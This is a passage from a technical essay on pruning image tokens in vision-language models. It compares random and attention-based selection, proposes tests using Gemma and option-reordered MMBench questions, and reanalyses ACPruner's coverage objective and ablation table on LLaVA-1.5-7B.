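| Gemma 4, early language-model layer | 280 | 53.1 | 19% | 22.2 |

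At Gemma's input, a random order requires 38 percent of the tokens, more than in any model with an encoder. After the first few layers, it requires 19 percent, about the same as in those models. We would expect this if exchanging information makes each token more useful and Gemma's early layers do some of the work of an encoder. The study also suggests this role for the early layers, with the caveat that the evidence comes from one model.

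Repair also differs from pruning because the degraded tokens stay in place and still contain much of the picture. At Gemma's input, each clean token passes through layers that combine it with degraded neighbours. In the other models, the encoder has already computed the clean tokens from a clean image. That alone could make them more effective at repair, even if a random subset would be no better at replacing deleted tokens.

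Gemma would also allow a test within a single model. The experimenter could delete the same random image tokens either at the input or after several layers. Both conditions should block the question's tokens from attending to the image in those layers, since the blocking itself might disrupt the model. Any advantage of later deletion would then come from exchange between image tokens, not from the question's tokens having already attended to them.

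### Questions that need the image

The last test in the table repeats random and scored pruning on questions that the model fails without the image. A single run without the image is a poor filter, because a model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Repeating each question with the options reordered, as MMBench does, works better. A model that guesses independently each time gets all four versions of a question right only 0.4 percent of the time.

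Researchers also need to choose questions on one run and score them on another. If they keep only the questions that the full model answered correctly, its score on that run is 100 percent by definition, and any repeat will look worse even without pruning. They can select questions using two of the option orders and measure accuracy on the other two. Questions that the model can answer without the image would serve as the control group.

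The blind baselines and Liao and colleagues' hard questions cover parts of this test, but they don't cover random pruning on the harder questions. The new test should also separate gist from detail, because both mixing and redundancy could explain high retention on gist alone.

### ACPruner and what attention coverage measures

If poor scores cause parity, a better selection method should clearly beat random pruning. One fault in current scores is that they don't distinguish between similar tokens. *When Attention Collapses* (2026) measures this with

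C = 1 − σ_local / σ_global,

where σ_local is the spread of attention scores among tokens with similar features and σ_global is the spread among all tokens. C rises in the deeper layers of the vision encoder, so a ranking by attention tends to keep clusters of near-duplicates.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPruner*, address this by choosing tokens that together "cover" the discarded ones. Their measure of coverage is how much attention a kept token paid to a discarded token in the vision encoder:

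c_ij = (1 / LH) Σ_l Σ_h A_ij^(l,h).

Here A_ij^(l,h) is the attention from token i to token j in layer l and head h, and the sum averages it over all L layers and H heads. The method then looks for the set S of k tokens that maximises

F(S) = Σ_j w_j^β max_{i in S} c_ij.

The sum covers every token j in the image. Each token counts only through the kept token that attended to it most, so keeping a second token that covers the same content adds little. The weight w_j combines the attention that j receives from [CLS] with j's similarity to the nouns in the question. β sets how strongly importance counts and is 1 in the main tests.

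Finding the best set exactly is impractical, so ACPruner starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the token that raises F most. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the highest possible F. The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of the answers.

They tested the parts of the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 of 576 tokens kept. The last column recalculates retention without TextVQA.

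| Selection | Retention, five benchmarks | TextVQA score | Retention without TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.9% | 57.6 | 98.8% |
| Feature similarity instead of attention | 96.0% | 53.1 | 97.2% |
| Importance weights alone | 95.5% | 53.3 | 96.5% |
| Attention coverage alone | 94.8% | 50.9 | 96.6% |
| Random | 87.0% | 33.0 | 94.6% |

ACPruner beats random pruning by 11.9 points and the version that uses feature similarity by 2.9. Most of the margin over random pruning comes from TextVQA, where the random score of 33.0 looks too low because Wen and colleagues measured 48.2 for random pruning on the same model with only 64 tokens. Without TextVQA, the margins are 4.2 points over random pruning and 1.6 over feature similarity. Attention coverage alone beats random pruning by 2.0 points, mostly because of POPE. Li and colleagues report only one random-pruning score for each benchmark,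 so the smaller margins are uncertain.

Even the smaller margin over random pruning supports the idea that poor scores contribute to random pruning matching score-based pruning. The margin also counts against the strong form of the mixing hypothesis, as does Cho and colleagues' search.

The margin over feature similarity seems to support the weak form. Li and colleagues argue that attention follows the flow of information in the encoder, so a kept token preserves content from the tokens it attended to. But attention weights don't measure how much content moved. Patches also tend to attend to related patches, and a set of tokens that covers every group of related patches would represent the image well even if no content had moved between patches.

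Another of their tests, which computed coverage from one layer at a time with the importance weights unchanged, favours this second reading. Their printed retention figures for this test match TextVQA alone, but averaging all five benchmarks as before gives 96.9 percent for the second-to-last layer and 97.0 percent for the last. LLaVA takes its tokens from the second-to-last layer, so the last layer's attention can't have moved anything into them. Yet the last layer's attention is just as good a guide to which tokens to keep. Much of ACPruner's success therefore probably comes from identifying related patches rather than tracking copied content.

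Removing patches before encoding could show whether ACPruner's lead depends on content copied from the discarded patches. ACPruner and the feature-similarity version would each choose 128 patches from the full image, and the encoder would then run again on only those patches. If ACPruner kept its lead, the lead couldn't depend on that content. If the lead disappeared, copying would be a plausible cause, provided that the incomplete input had damaged both sets of tokens equally.
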